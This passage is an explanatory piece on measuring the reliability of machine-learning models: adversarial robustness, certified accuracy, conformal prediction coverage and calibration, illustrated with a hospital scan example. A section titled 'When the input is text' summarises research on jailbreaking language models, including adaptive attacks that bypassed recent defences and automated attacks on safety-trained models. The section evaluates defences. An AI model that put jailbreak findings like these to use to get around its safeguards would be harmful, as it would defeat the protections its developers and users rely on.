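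The note also reports that some successful changes within 8/255 mislead human viewers the same way they mislead the model. If so, changes within the usual budget can alter an image's true label, and some "errors" on such images are reasonable readings of the altered picture.

RobustBench tries to limit these problems by excluding models that have zero gradients, make randomised predictions or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. AutoAttack also flags its own results when they look doubtful. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and aims to show the best known estimate of each model's adversarial accuracy, so a model's listed accuracy can fall after publication.

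### Proving robustness from below

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness. It counts only the inputs for which someone has proved that no allowed change can alter the model's correct answer, and an input without a proof may still be robust. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods, which settle every case, could not handle networks beyond a moderate size. Faster methods sometimes fail to certify an input that is robust.

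Randomized smoothing is a way to certify large networks. It builds a new classifier on top of the old one. To label a scan, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds independent random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original classifier on them all and returns the most common label. The certificate depends on how clearly that label wins. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower estimate, p, of how often it wins. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of:

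R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5 and the model labels at least 90% of the copies "malignant", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. If it labels at least 99% of them "malignant", R rises to 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the scan moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case in which the original classifier labels 90% of the copies "malignant", where all the copies it labels as something else lie on the side towards which the attacker pushes the scan. Even then, if the push is shorter than R, the classifier still labels more than half of the copies "malignant". The proof assumes nothing about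 the original classifier, which can be a network of any size.

This guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the hospital would have to use that version instead of the original. Because p is estimated from a sample, each certificate in Cohen and colleagues' experiments had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. In everyday use, the smoothed classifier runs on far fewer copies and gives no answer when the vote is close. An attacker may still be able to prevent it from answering with a change within the certified distance.

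Adding noise also lowers accuracy. With σ at 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a distance of 0.5, and the smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of unaltered images. Certifying a distance of 3 required raising σ to 1, which reduced certified accuracy to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%. Later systems first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports new best certified accuracies on three standard data sets with this approach, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds on it.

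Certified and adversarial accuracy give lower and upper bounds on true robust accuracy only if they refer to the same model and the same threat model. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.64 is of little use to a hospital concerned about ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, because changing every pixel of a 400,000-pixel scan by 8/255 amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 20. If the hospital obtained matching certificates for 180 of its 1,000 scans, the model's true robust accuracy would lie between 18% and its adversarial accuracy of 30%, with 120 scans undecided. The two bounds can be very close on easy problems. For one model that reads handwritten digits, Croce and Hein give a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%.

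### Adversarial training and its cost

One of the two defences in the 2018 study that did not hide their gradients was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary training looks for the network that has the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss that any allowed change can produce:

minimise the average over training examples of (highest loss within the threat model)

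PGD searches for an altered version of each training image that increases the network's loss, the network trains on that version, and the process repeats with a new attack on the updated network. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the method's claims, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack later lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 44.04%. By March 2021, the best model on RobustBench had reached 66.56% under the same perturbation budget, using a larger network and extra data.

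In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench's four main leaderboards with ordinary classifiers. In July 2026 the most robust model on each was:

| Data set and budget | Adversarial accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best non-robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
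| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four leading defences date from 2024, and RobustBench had no newer entries. So the strongest known defence on CIFAR-10 still fails on about a quarter of the images under changes of at most eight brightness levels.

The usual complaint about adversarial training is that it lowers ordinary accuracy, though it also affects a model's confidence and the size of its prediction sets. The last column of the table exaggerates the loss of accuracy because the best non-robust classifiers often have a different design from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same design, the average loss was 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 7.9 with the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure comes from only ten models.

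Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis for the view that the trade-off is inherent, and later work for the view that better definitions or training could remove it. The loss may occur because some faint patterns help predict the label but are easy for an attacker to alter, so a robust model cannot rely on them. The gap has narrowed over the years, and at least one robust model slightly outperforms its ordinary counterpart.

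Suppose an adversarially trained version of the hospital's model reads 780 of 1,000 unaltered scans correctly instead of 840, and 450 of 1,000 attacked scans instead of 300. It loses 60 correct answers on the unaltered scans and gains 150 on the attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 29% of all scans. A hospital might still prefer it at a much lower rate of attack, because an attacker can choose the most harmful error. Adversarial accuracy doesn't measure that harm, since it counts a malignant tumour labelled as a cyst the same as a cyst labelled as a benign tumour.

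The figure also covers only one budget. Two models with 30% adversarial accuracy at 8/255 could have very different accuracy at 4/255, and the hospital might care more about the smaller changes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the de facto standard, but finds evaluation at one fixed budget brittle and favours testing over a range of budgets. Adversarial accuracy also depends on the distance used. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited protection under other distances.

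### When the input is text

An attack on an image model reveals an error only if the altered picture still shows the same thing. A budget limits pixel changes so that the attacker can't simply turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. Language models face a different kind of attack, the jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developer wants it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the developer wants the model to refuse under any prompt, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to and the attack has no natural limit.

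A successful attack is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier, because whether a paragraph is harmful is a matter of judgement. Evaluators usually leave that judgement to another language model. Rando and colleagues warn that many of these automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. The search for attacks is also weaker, because words cannot change by tiny amounts, which makes gradients a poor guide. Human experts were still finding better attacks than automated methods were. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a poor search, as it did for the image defences of 2018.

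The same overestimates have appeared for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had often reported rates near zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on the production models of seven companies. These attacks show that the weaknesses are real, but a success rate cannot be calculated without the number of failed attempts.

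Evaluators often limit the number of prompts an attacker may try. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that with a limit of ten, a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth both score as 100% broken. They propose measuring the attacker's computation instead, and tested ten models with three attacks. The choice of attack could reverse the ranking of two models. Within ten steps, a gradient-based attack succeeded on 36% of harmful requests to the model Qwen3-4B and on 67% of those to a version with extra safety training. When a second language model kept rewriting the prompt, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% of those to the safety-trained version.

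Computation is also an imperfect budget for an attack, because the total includes the operations needed to run the target model, which rise in proportion to its size. To succeed on half of the requests, the gradient-based attack needed about 20 trillion operations per request against a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and about 400 trillion against one with 7 billion. The 14-fold increase in size would account for most of that 20-fold difference even if the larger model were no harder to fool.

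## How is interval coverage measured, and what does a guarantee of it cover?

To measure coverage, the hospital counts how many of the 1,000 true diameters lie inside their intervals. If 893 do, the empirical coverage is 89.3%, against a nominal level of 90%. When true coverage is 90%, results on 1,000 scans vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so 89.3% is consistent with the nominal level, but 84% would be a clear failure.

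Coverage means little without the width of the intervals or, for a classifier, the number of labels in the sets. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) compared ten methods on 11 standard data sets at a nominal level of 90%. The eight methods that used conformal prediction all had an average coverage between 89.9% and 90.4%, but their average widths ranged from 1.40 to 3.06 times the outcome's average size.

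Interval width isn't a useful measure without coverage, either. One neural network with no conformal correction produced narrow intervals, with an average width of 1.49, but they contained the true value in only 88.5% of cases. Romano and colleagues also cite a study in which the coverage of similar networks ranged from the nominal 95% to well below 50%, depending on their tuning.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

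Angelopoulos and Bates describe split conformal prediction as the most widely used version of the method. It starts with a finished model and a held-out set. For the diameter model, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the n held-out scans and record the size of each error in millimetres.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the target level and round up to a whole number, k.
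4. Take the kth smallest error as the threshold, and report every new prediction plus or minus that amount.

Suppose the hospital has only nine held-out scans, with errors of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3, 3.0 and 4.6 mm, and wants 80% coverage. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 3.0 mm. If the model predicts 17 mm for the next lesion, the interval is 14 to 20 mm.

This works because the next lesion's error, when added to the other nine, is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, provided the ten scans are exchangeable and no two errors are equal. The interval contains the true diameter when the new error is at most 3.0 mm, which happens when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, so the probability is 8 in 10.

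This argument uses only the order of the errors, so it works for any model and any pattern of errors. A poor model makes large errors on the held-out scans as well as on new ones, which raises the threshold and widens the intervals. But the engineers must finish training the model before they use the held-out scans. If they trained it on those scans, its errors on them would tend to be smaller than its errors on new scans, and the ten positions would no longer be equally likely.

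A small held-out set also limits how high the target coverage can be. For 90% coverage, the hospital would use the ninth smallest error, 4.6 mm. For 95%, k would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the rule gives an infinitely wide interval. A finite interval at 95% requires at least 19 held-out cases. If no errors are equal, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as the set grows and is 0.2 percentage points with 500 held-out scans.

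### The luck of the held-out draw

The 80% guarantee is an average over both the held-out scans and the new scan, but the hospital draws only one held-out set and may use the resulting threshold for years. If those nine scans happened to be easy, the threshold is too low for every later patient.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, studied how much coverage depends on this draw. When the errors have no ties, the true coverage for a given held-out set follows a known bell-like distribution:

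true coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = (n + 1) × (1 − target level), rounded down

At a 90% target, the standard deviation of true coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 held-out cases and about 1 point with 999. With 99 cases, roughly one hospital in six would have true coverage below 87%, even if every hospital followed the procedure correctly. With nine cases and an 80% target, the standard deviation is 12 points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 held-out cases, which typically gives true coverage between 88% and 92% at a 90% target.

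Setting the threshold on 500 held-out scans gives the hospital's coverage a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and measuring that coverage on 1,000 test scans adds another 0.95. The combined standard deviation is about 1.6 points, so a measured coverage of 88% would not prove that anybody had made a mistake, though it might still mean that coverage for later patients will be below 90%.

A hospital that wants more certainty can set a higher coverage target. Suppose it wants a 95% chance that its one threshold gives a true coverage of at least 90%. A simple formula from Vovk adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) to the 90%, where δ is the accepted chance of falling short and n is the number of held-out scans. With δ at 0.05 and n at 500, the margin is 5.5 points, so the target would be 95.5%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution shows that about 92% is enough.

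### Scores for classifiers

The same procedure works with any score that measures how badly a possible answer fits a case. For the diameter, the score is the size of the error. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. The choice of score doesn't affect the marginal guarantee, but it determines how large the sets are and which patients' sets miss the true answer. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score of random noise gives valid coverage, though the sets are then random collections of labels.

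The simplest score for a classifier is one minus the probability the model gave to the true label. If a held-out scan shows a malignant tumour and the model gave "malignant" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new scan contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

This score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover too many easy cases and too few hard ones. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, trace the problem to the use of one probability cut-off for both. They propose a cumulative score, which Angelopoulos and Bates call adaptive prediction sets (APS). It ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the true label. For a new scan, the model adds labels in the same order until the total reaches the threshold. With a threshold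 of 0.9 for APS, the two scores give these sets:

| Probabilities | Labels with at least 30% | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant 97%, benign 2%, cyst 1% | Malignant | Malignant |
| Malignant 40%, benign 35%, cyst 25% | Malignant, benign | All three |

If the model's probabilities are right, the 30% cut-off includes the true label for 97% of scans like the first but only 75% of scans like the second. APS includes it for 97% and 100%. To avoid this excess coverage, the original version of APS sometimes leaves out the last label at random. With exactly correct probabilities and plenty of held-out data, its coverage would then be close to 90% on both kinds of scan.

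Romano and colleagues tested both scores on simulated data with ten labels, repeating the experiment 100 times. All methods had 90% coverage overall. They then searched the input space for the slice with the lowest coverage, among slices containing at least a tenth of the cases. The simple score fell well short of 90% there even with the true probabilities, but APS with the true probabilities did not. APS also did well on images of handwritten digits when a neural network supplied the probabilities. With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, every method fell short in the worst slice, apparently because the forest estimated probabilities poorly.

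### Intervals that widen where prediction is hard

Intervals of plus or minus 3.0 mm have the same weakness as a single probability cut-off. They are too wide for lesions that are easy to measure and too narrow for difficult ones. Conformalized quantile regression starts with intervals that vary in width. Engineers train a model to predict, for each scan, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the diameters the lesion could have. For the 95th percentile, they use a loss that penalises a prediction below the true diameter 19 times as heavily as one equally far above it.

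The range between the two percentiles should contain 90% of the true diameters, but the model may have learned the percentiles badly. The conformal step corrects this. The score is the distance from the true diameter to the nearer end of the range, counted as negative if the diameter lies inside the range. If the range is 13 to 18 mm, a lesion of 19.2 mm scores 1.2 and a lesion of 16 mm scores −2. A threshold of 0.6 extends every range by 0.6 mm at each end, while a negative threshold shrinks every range.

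In the 2019 comparison, fixed-width intervals around a neural network's predictions had an average width of 2.16. Dividing each error by an estimate of the case's difficulty reduced the average to 1.81, and conformalized quantile regression reduced it to 1.40. Romano and colleagues explain that the difficulty estimate comes from errors on the training data, which are misleadingly small when a network fits those data almost perfectly.

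The standard version of conformalized quantile regression doesn't control which side the misses fall on. A surgeon may worry much more about a lesion above the interval than one below it. The method can also guarantee each side separately, with at most 5% of lesions above the interval and at most 5% below. In the experiments with neural networks, this increased the average interval width from 1.40 to 1.58.

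### Marginal and conditional coverage

Marginal coverage can hide failures in a small group, as it did with the lesions over 30 mm. For example, if the intervals contain the true diameter for 95% of patients in nine tenths of the population and for 45% of patients in the remaining tenth, marginal coverage is still 90%.

Conditional coverage would rule this out. In its strictest form, it requires:

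P(truth is in the set | input = x) ≥ 90%, for every input x

Here x is all the information the model receives about a patient, so the requirement applies to each possible scan as well as to each group.

### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

Building on a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the population. The result applies when every exact input has zero probability, which is a reasonable assumption for detailed scans. If a method guarantees 90% conditional coverage for every possible population, then for almost any input its prediction set has infinite length at least 90% of the time. For a classifier, each label must appear in the set at least 90% of the time, so with three labels the average set would contain at least 2.7 of them.

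This is because a finite sample gives almost no information about one exact input. The hospital has never seen a scan identical to the next patient's, so its data can't exclude a population in which the few scans almost exactly like this one come from lesions of 200 mm. A method that guarantees coverage in every population must provide it in that one too, so its interval must usually include 200 mm. The same argument applies to any other diameter.

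A method can satisfy the definition without providing any information about a patient's lesion. For each patient, a computer could report "any diameter at all" with a probability of 90% and an empty set otherwise, which would give every patient exactly 90% coverage.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a weaker guarantee, which requires 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however oddly the group is defined. A crude way to meet this requirement is to aim for 99% marginal coverage. Even if all the misses fell in one group containing a tenth of the population, the intervals would miss only 10% of that group. But 99% intervals can be much wider than 90% intervals, and the paper proves that no method can achieve an essentially better average width than this solution or a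 randomised version of it. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for intervals that aim to contain only the average or median outcome for a given input.

The hospital can still get a guarantee for groups that it names in advance. Vovk describes a version of split conformal prediction that compares each new case only with held-out cases from the same group. The groups can also be defined by the true label. The hospital could then require that at least 90% of malignant tumours have "malignant" in their prediction set, which a marginal guarantee doesn't ensure.

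A group's true coverage depends more on which scans happen to be held out when the group is small. If only 50 of the 500 held-out scans come from a group, the standard deviation of its true coverage is about 4 percentage points. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold from any sufficiently large group the patient belongs to. They show that this can give reasonably narrow intervals if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of held-out data.

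*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists further ways to avoid part of the impossibility result. One way is to give each case a weight that depends on its input and require the weighted coverage to be right. Coverage for a named group is the special case where patients in the group have weight 1 and everyone else has weight 0.

### Finding where coverage fails

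Without a guarantee, the hospital can still check its coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage within each group and reporting the lowest figure, or grouping cases by the size of their prediction sets. Grouping by size doesn't help with fixed-width intervals, which are all the same size. The lowest figure among several groups is also biased downwards. If ten groups of 100 patients each have a true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured coverage will be about 85% on average.

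*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026; method first released December 2025) uses a classifier to search for inputs where coverage is too high or too low. Each test case gets a 1 if its prediction set contained the true value and a 0 if it didn't, and the classifier tries to predict these results from the inputs. If every input has 90% coverage, the best possible prediction is a constant 90%. If the classifier does better than that constant on cases outside its training data, it has found inputs where coverage differs from 90%. The size of its advantage gives an estimate of the miscoverage. With a suitable loss, this is the average absolute gap between 90% and the coverage at each input.

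To test the method, Braun and colleagues simulated data with eight input variables, only one of which affected how unpredictable the outcome was. They compared fixed-width conformal intervals with ideal intervals that had 90% coverage at every input. With 1,500 test cases, the measures gave:

| Measure | Fixed-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average gap | 0.098 | 0 |
| Gap found by the classifier | 0.091 | −0.005 |
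| Average gap across groups of similar inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage in the worst slice | 0.740 | 0.790 |

The grouped measure was barely different for the bad intervals and the ideal ones, because grouping by all eight variables mixed cases with high and low coverage. The worst-slice measure should have been 0.90 for the ideal intervals, but it came out lower because a search through many slices finds some where coverage is low by chance. In their work on APS, Romano and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the slice on one part of the test data and measuring its coverage on the rest.

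Apart from sampling noise, the classifier's estimate cannot exceed the true gap, but a weak classifier may miss most of it. On eight real data sets, simple grouping found on average about 34% of the largest gap that any method found, compared with 69% to 73% for the four best classifiers. An estimate near zero is therefore reassuring only if the classifier was good enough to find a problem. In a comparison of conformal methods on 12 data sets, those designed to approximate conditional coverage came closest to it, though often with larger prediction sets.

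### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden failures of coverage in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Two models used measurements from a participant's first visit to predict biological markers and cognitive test scores 12, 24 and 48 months later. The data came from two long-term studies, one with 400 participants and 26 measurements and the other with 658 participants and seven. A prediction counted as covering a later visit only if its intervals contained all the measurements available from that visit.

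The audit examined up to nine attributes in each study, including age, sex, genetic risk and severity of disease. For each attribute except sex, which has no obvious direction of risk, the researchers chose the highest-risk group before they looked at its coverage. With two models and nominal levels of 90% and 95%, this gave 68 combinations. The researchers tried both a single threshold for the whole population and separate thresholds for each group.

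Overall coverage was at the nominal level, but Zhong and colleagues report that coverage for the high-risk group fell more than 1 point short in 57 of the 68 combinations. In the abstract, they attribute all 57 to population-wide thresholds, but their detailed results show a failure rate of 44% for population-wide thresholds and 71% for separate ones. The 57 therefore appears to count every combination in which at least one method failed.

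With the population-wide threshold, coverage for groups at high clinical or genetic risk fell short of the target by 6.1 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Demographic groups had no average shortfall, although coverage for people aged 80 or over was about 5 points too low. Results for single groups are much less certain, so the pattern across many groups is better evidence than any one result. In the 400-person study, for example, one model's intervals covered 82.5% of visits by people with the most severe dementia ratings, against a target of 90%, but that figure comes from only 40 visits and has a standard error of about 6 points.

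Zhong and colleagues identify a different cause for each method's failures. A population-wide threshold is too low for a group whose large errors are larger than other people's, and collecting more data from the same population doesn't help. The larger the group, the less its coverage can fall below the overall rate. If overall coverage is 90%, a group that makes up half the population must have at least 80%, but a group that makes up a tenth could have none.

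When a group has too few held-out cases, the usual rule for setting a separate threshold gives infinite intervals. Zhong and colleagues considered these useless to a clinician, so they used the group's largest held-out error instead, which gives up the guarantee. With four held-out cases, for example, coverage is 80% on average, however high the target. At a 95% target, intervals for people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, covered only 58% of 45 visits, partly because of this substitution.

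Their repair keeps a separate threshold for each group but pools held-out errors from ten rounds of training and testing, with each error coming from a model that had not trained on that person. This raised the typical number of held-out visits per group and forecast date from about 17 to about 78. They also never let a group's threshold fall below the population-wide one. Coverage for people with severe dementia ratings rose from 82.5% to 90%, with intervals about twice as wide. Across all the high-risk groups, the repair reached the target in 91% of cases, with a median interval width 1.2 times that of a pooled population-wide threshold. However, pooling lowers the formally guaranteed coverage to roughly 80% for a nominal level of 90%.

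The repair worked less well for people who belonged to two high-risk groups at once. The pooled data contained only about 12 held-out cases of APOE4 carriers with severe dementia ratings. Coverage for this group remained near 91%, below the 95% target. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for this group alone with a finite interval would have required at least 19 held-out cases.

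## Can a model pass one of the three tests and fail the others?

A small invented example can produce all eight combinations of passing and failing the tests for calibration, robustness and coverage. Results for real image classifiers are less clear-cut, but in studies of several hundred of them, a model's resistance to attack barely predicts how accurate its confidence is.

### Eight models from two features

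Suppose half of all lesions are malignant and half are benign. Every scan has two features, each of which points to one label. Feature W is a faint pattern in the pixels that points to the true label 90% of the time, but an attacker can flip it to point to the other label. Feature S is the outline of the lesion, which points to the true label 80% of the time and which the attacker can't change. As in standard evaluations, the attacker knows each scan's true label.

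The engineers' choice of feature determines the model's adversarial accuracy. A model that follows W labels 90% of unaltered scans correctly. The attacker flips W on the scans the model labels correctly and leaves the other 10% alone, so every answer is wrong and adversarial accuracy is 0%. A model that follows S is right on 80% of scans with or without an attack.

Calibration depends on how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80%. If engineers make both models state 99% without changing their answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.09 for the first model and 0.19 for the second.

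Coverage depends on how often the model returns both labels instead of one. A set with both labels always contains the truth, while a set with one label contains it as often as the model is right. If the model returns both labels on a randomly chosen share q of scans, then:

coverage = q + (1 − q) × accuracy

To reach 95% coverage, q must be one half with W and three quarters with S. If the model never returns both labels, its coverage equals its accuracy, which is below 95%.

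In the table, a model passes the robustness test if an attack makes none of its correct answers wrong, the calibration test if its ECE is zero, and the coverage test if its interval coverage is at least 95%.

| Feature | Confidence | Returns both labels | Adversarial accuracy | ECE | Coverage | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | Half the time | 0% | 0 | 95% | Calibration, coverage |
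| W | 90% | Never | 0% | 0 | 90% | Calibration |
| W | 99% | Half the time | 0% | 0.09 | 95% | Coverage |
| W | 99% | Never | 0% | 0.09 | 90% | None |
| S | 80% | Three quarters of the time | 80% | 0 | 95% | All three |
| S | 80% | Never | 80% | 0 | 80% | Robustness, calibration |
| S | 99% | Three quarters of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 95% | Robustness, coverage |
| S | 99% | Never | 80% | 0.19 | 80% | Robustness |

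Split conformal prediction would also return both labels for randomly chosen scans here if it broke ties at random. These models give every scan the same confidence, so only chance can decide which scans get both labels.

Accuracy on unaltered scans is a poor predictor of the other results in the table. The W models are right more often than the S models on these scans, but their accuracy under attack is 0%. If the two features err independently, W is right in about 69% of the cases where they disagree, so a model that used both features could do no better on unaltered scans than one that always followed W. An engineer who looked only at accuracy on those scans would therefore choose a model that fails under attack.

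### The same model under attack

The ECE and coverage figures in the table are for unaltered scans. The W model in the top row passes both tests, with an ECE of 0 and coverage of 95%. Under attack, all its answers are wrong but its confidence is still 90%, so its ECE rises to 0.9. Its prediction sets then contain the true label only when they contain both labels, so coverage falls to 50%.

An attacker who doesn't know the diagnoses can do almost as much damage by flipping W on every scan. The model is then right only on the 10% of scans where W was originally wrong, its ECE is 0.8, and coverage is 55%.

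The attack has no effect on the S models. The S model that passed all three tests still has an ECE of 0 and coverage of 95%, and those that state 99% confidence are just as overconfident as before.

### Five hundred image classifiers

The example shows that the definitions don't require the three properties to occur together. They could still tend to do so in real models, for instance if the training that made models hard to fool also tended to make their confidence accurate. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) looked for such links in more than 500 image classifiers. They took 234 existing models from WILDS, a public set of tasks with natural distribution shifts, and trained another 287 themselves.

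The models covered three tasks: naming the species in photographs from wildlife cameras, with 182 possible labels; identifying 62 kinds of land use in satellite images; and detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The shifts came from cameras in new places, images from later years and slides from other hospitals.

Corso and colleagues gave each model five scores, on which higher is better. Two were for ordinary accuracy and for the ability to flag inputs that have nothing to do with the task. The other three were:

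- **Adversarial robustness:** accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, divided by ordinary accuracy.
- **Shift robustness:** accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over two natural shifts and one set of artificially corrupted images.
- **Calibration:** the average ECE on the ordinary data and the three shifted sets, rescaled so that an ECE of 0 scores 1 and an ECE of 0.5 scores 0.

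Dividing accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy keeps a model from looking robust merely because it was accurate before the attack. A model that falls from 80% to 40% under attack scores 0.5, and so does one that falls from 60% to 30%. A yes-or-no classifier that guessed at random with 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.5.

They then calculated R-squared for each pair of scores. This is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line based on the other can account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Some of the results were:

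| Pair of scores | Wildlife | Land use | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness and calibration | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial robustness and shift robustness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shift robustness and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Even the R-squared of 0.06 is tiny in practice. Knowing a model's adversarial robustness would reduce the typical error in guessing its calibration score by only about 3%. With an R-squared of 0.32, the reduction would be about 18%.

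Shift robustness and calibration were positively correlated on all three tasks. The correlation was strongest among models that Corso and colleagues had fine-tuned, meaning they took a large network already trained on other images and trained it further on the task. For these models, R-squared was 0.57, 0.42 and 0.78. Adversarial robustness and calibration were unrelated even in this group, with R-squared values of 0.05, 0.00 and 0.00.

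Part of the link between shift robustness and calibration probably comes from the scoring, because three of the four data sets used to score calibration are the same shifted sets used to score shift robustness. If a model's accuracy drops on slides from a new hospital while its confidence stays high, both scores fall. The adversarial score has no such overlap, because Corso and colleagues attacked only ordinary images and never measured calibration under attack.

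Changes to a model could also improve one score without improving another. Temperature scaling usually improved calibration but had no strong effect on adversarial robustness. On the cancer task, fine-tuning improved calibration and shift robustness but significantly reduced adversarial robustness. Combining the outputs of several models improved nearly every score, so improving calibration doesn't have to reduce robustness.

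### What the low correlations leave open

Before calculating the correlations, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average from its members' scores. This removes correlations that arise only because the methods differ, but it also removes some information a hospital might want. Suppose every adversarially trained model scored 0.5 for robustness and 0.9 for calibration, and every ordinary model scored 0.1 and 0.6. The two scores would be perfectly correlated, but after the subtraction every score would be zero and there would be no correlation to measure. The published correlations therefore describe differences among models built in similar ways.

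A relationship between calibration and robustness is also hard to detect if all the models in a group are about equally easy to fool, because their robustness varies little. Corso and colleagues warn that models better or worse than theirs may show other relationships. R-squared would miss a relationship that isn't roughly linear, such as calibration that is best at middling robustness.

Measurement noise weakens correlations further. AutoAttack is slow, so it was run on only 128 images per model. An adversarial accuracy of 40% on that many images has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. Noise of that size could make the measured correlations somewhat weaker than the true ones, but it could hardly hide a close relationship among models whose robustness varied widely.

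### A larger comparison

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on nine properties and didn't subtract group averages. They used rank correlation to measure whether models that rank higher on one property tend to rank higher on another. Adversarial robustness and calibration error had no statistically significant correlation. With 326 models, a rank correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant at the usual 5% level, so the one they measured must have been smaller. The result was the same when they replaced their own two attacks with AutoAttack.

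Their results include real counterparts to four of the combinations in the two-feature example:

| Model | Share of accuracy kept under attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a widely used older network | 3% | 0.0021 |
| B-cos networks, designed to be easier to interpret (average of 12) | 2% | 0.0115 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, a newer network | 28% | 0.0023 |
| CLIP-L/14, trained on images with captions | 32% | 0.0110 |

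These calibration errors look much smaller than those in earlier examples because Hesse and colleagues combined the ECE with a class-wise measure, which is very small when averaged over 1,000 labels. Only the comparison between models matters here. ResNet50 and ConvNeXtV2-B are about equally well calibrated, although one keeps nine times as much of its accuracy under attack as the other.

The 28% and 32% indicate robustness only by comparison. They come from two fairly simple attacks, and nearly all the models without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. Among 11 pairs of networks, adversarial training raised the share of accuracy kept under AutoAttack from 4% to 68%. Calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068, but that difference could easily be chance.

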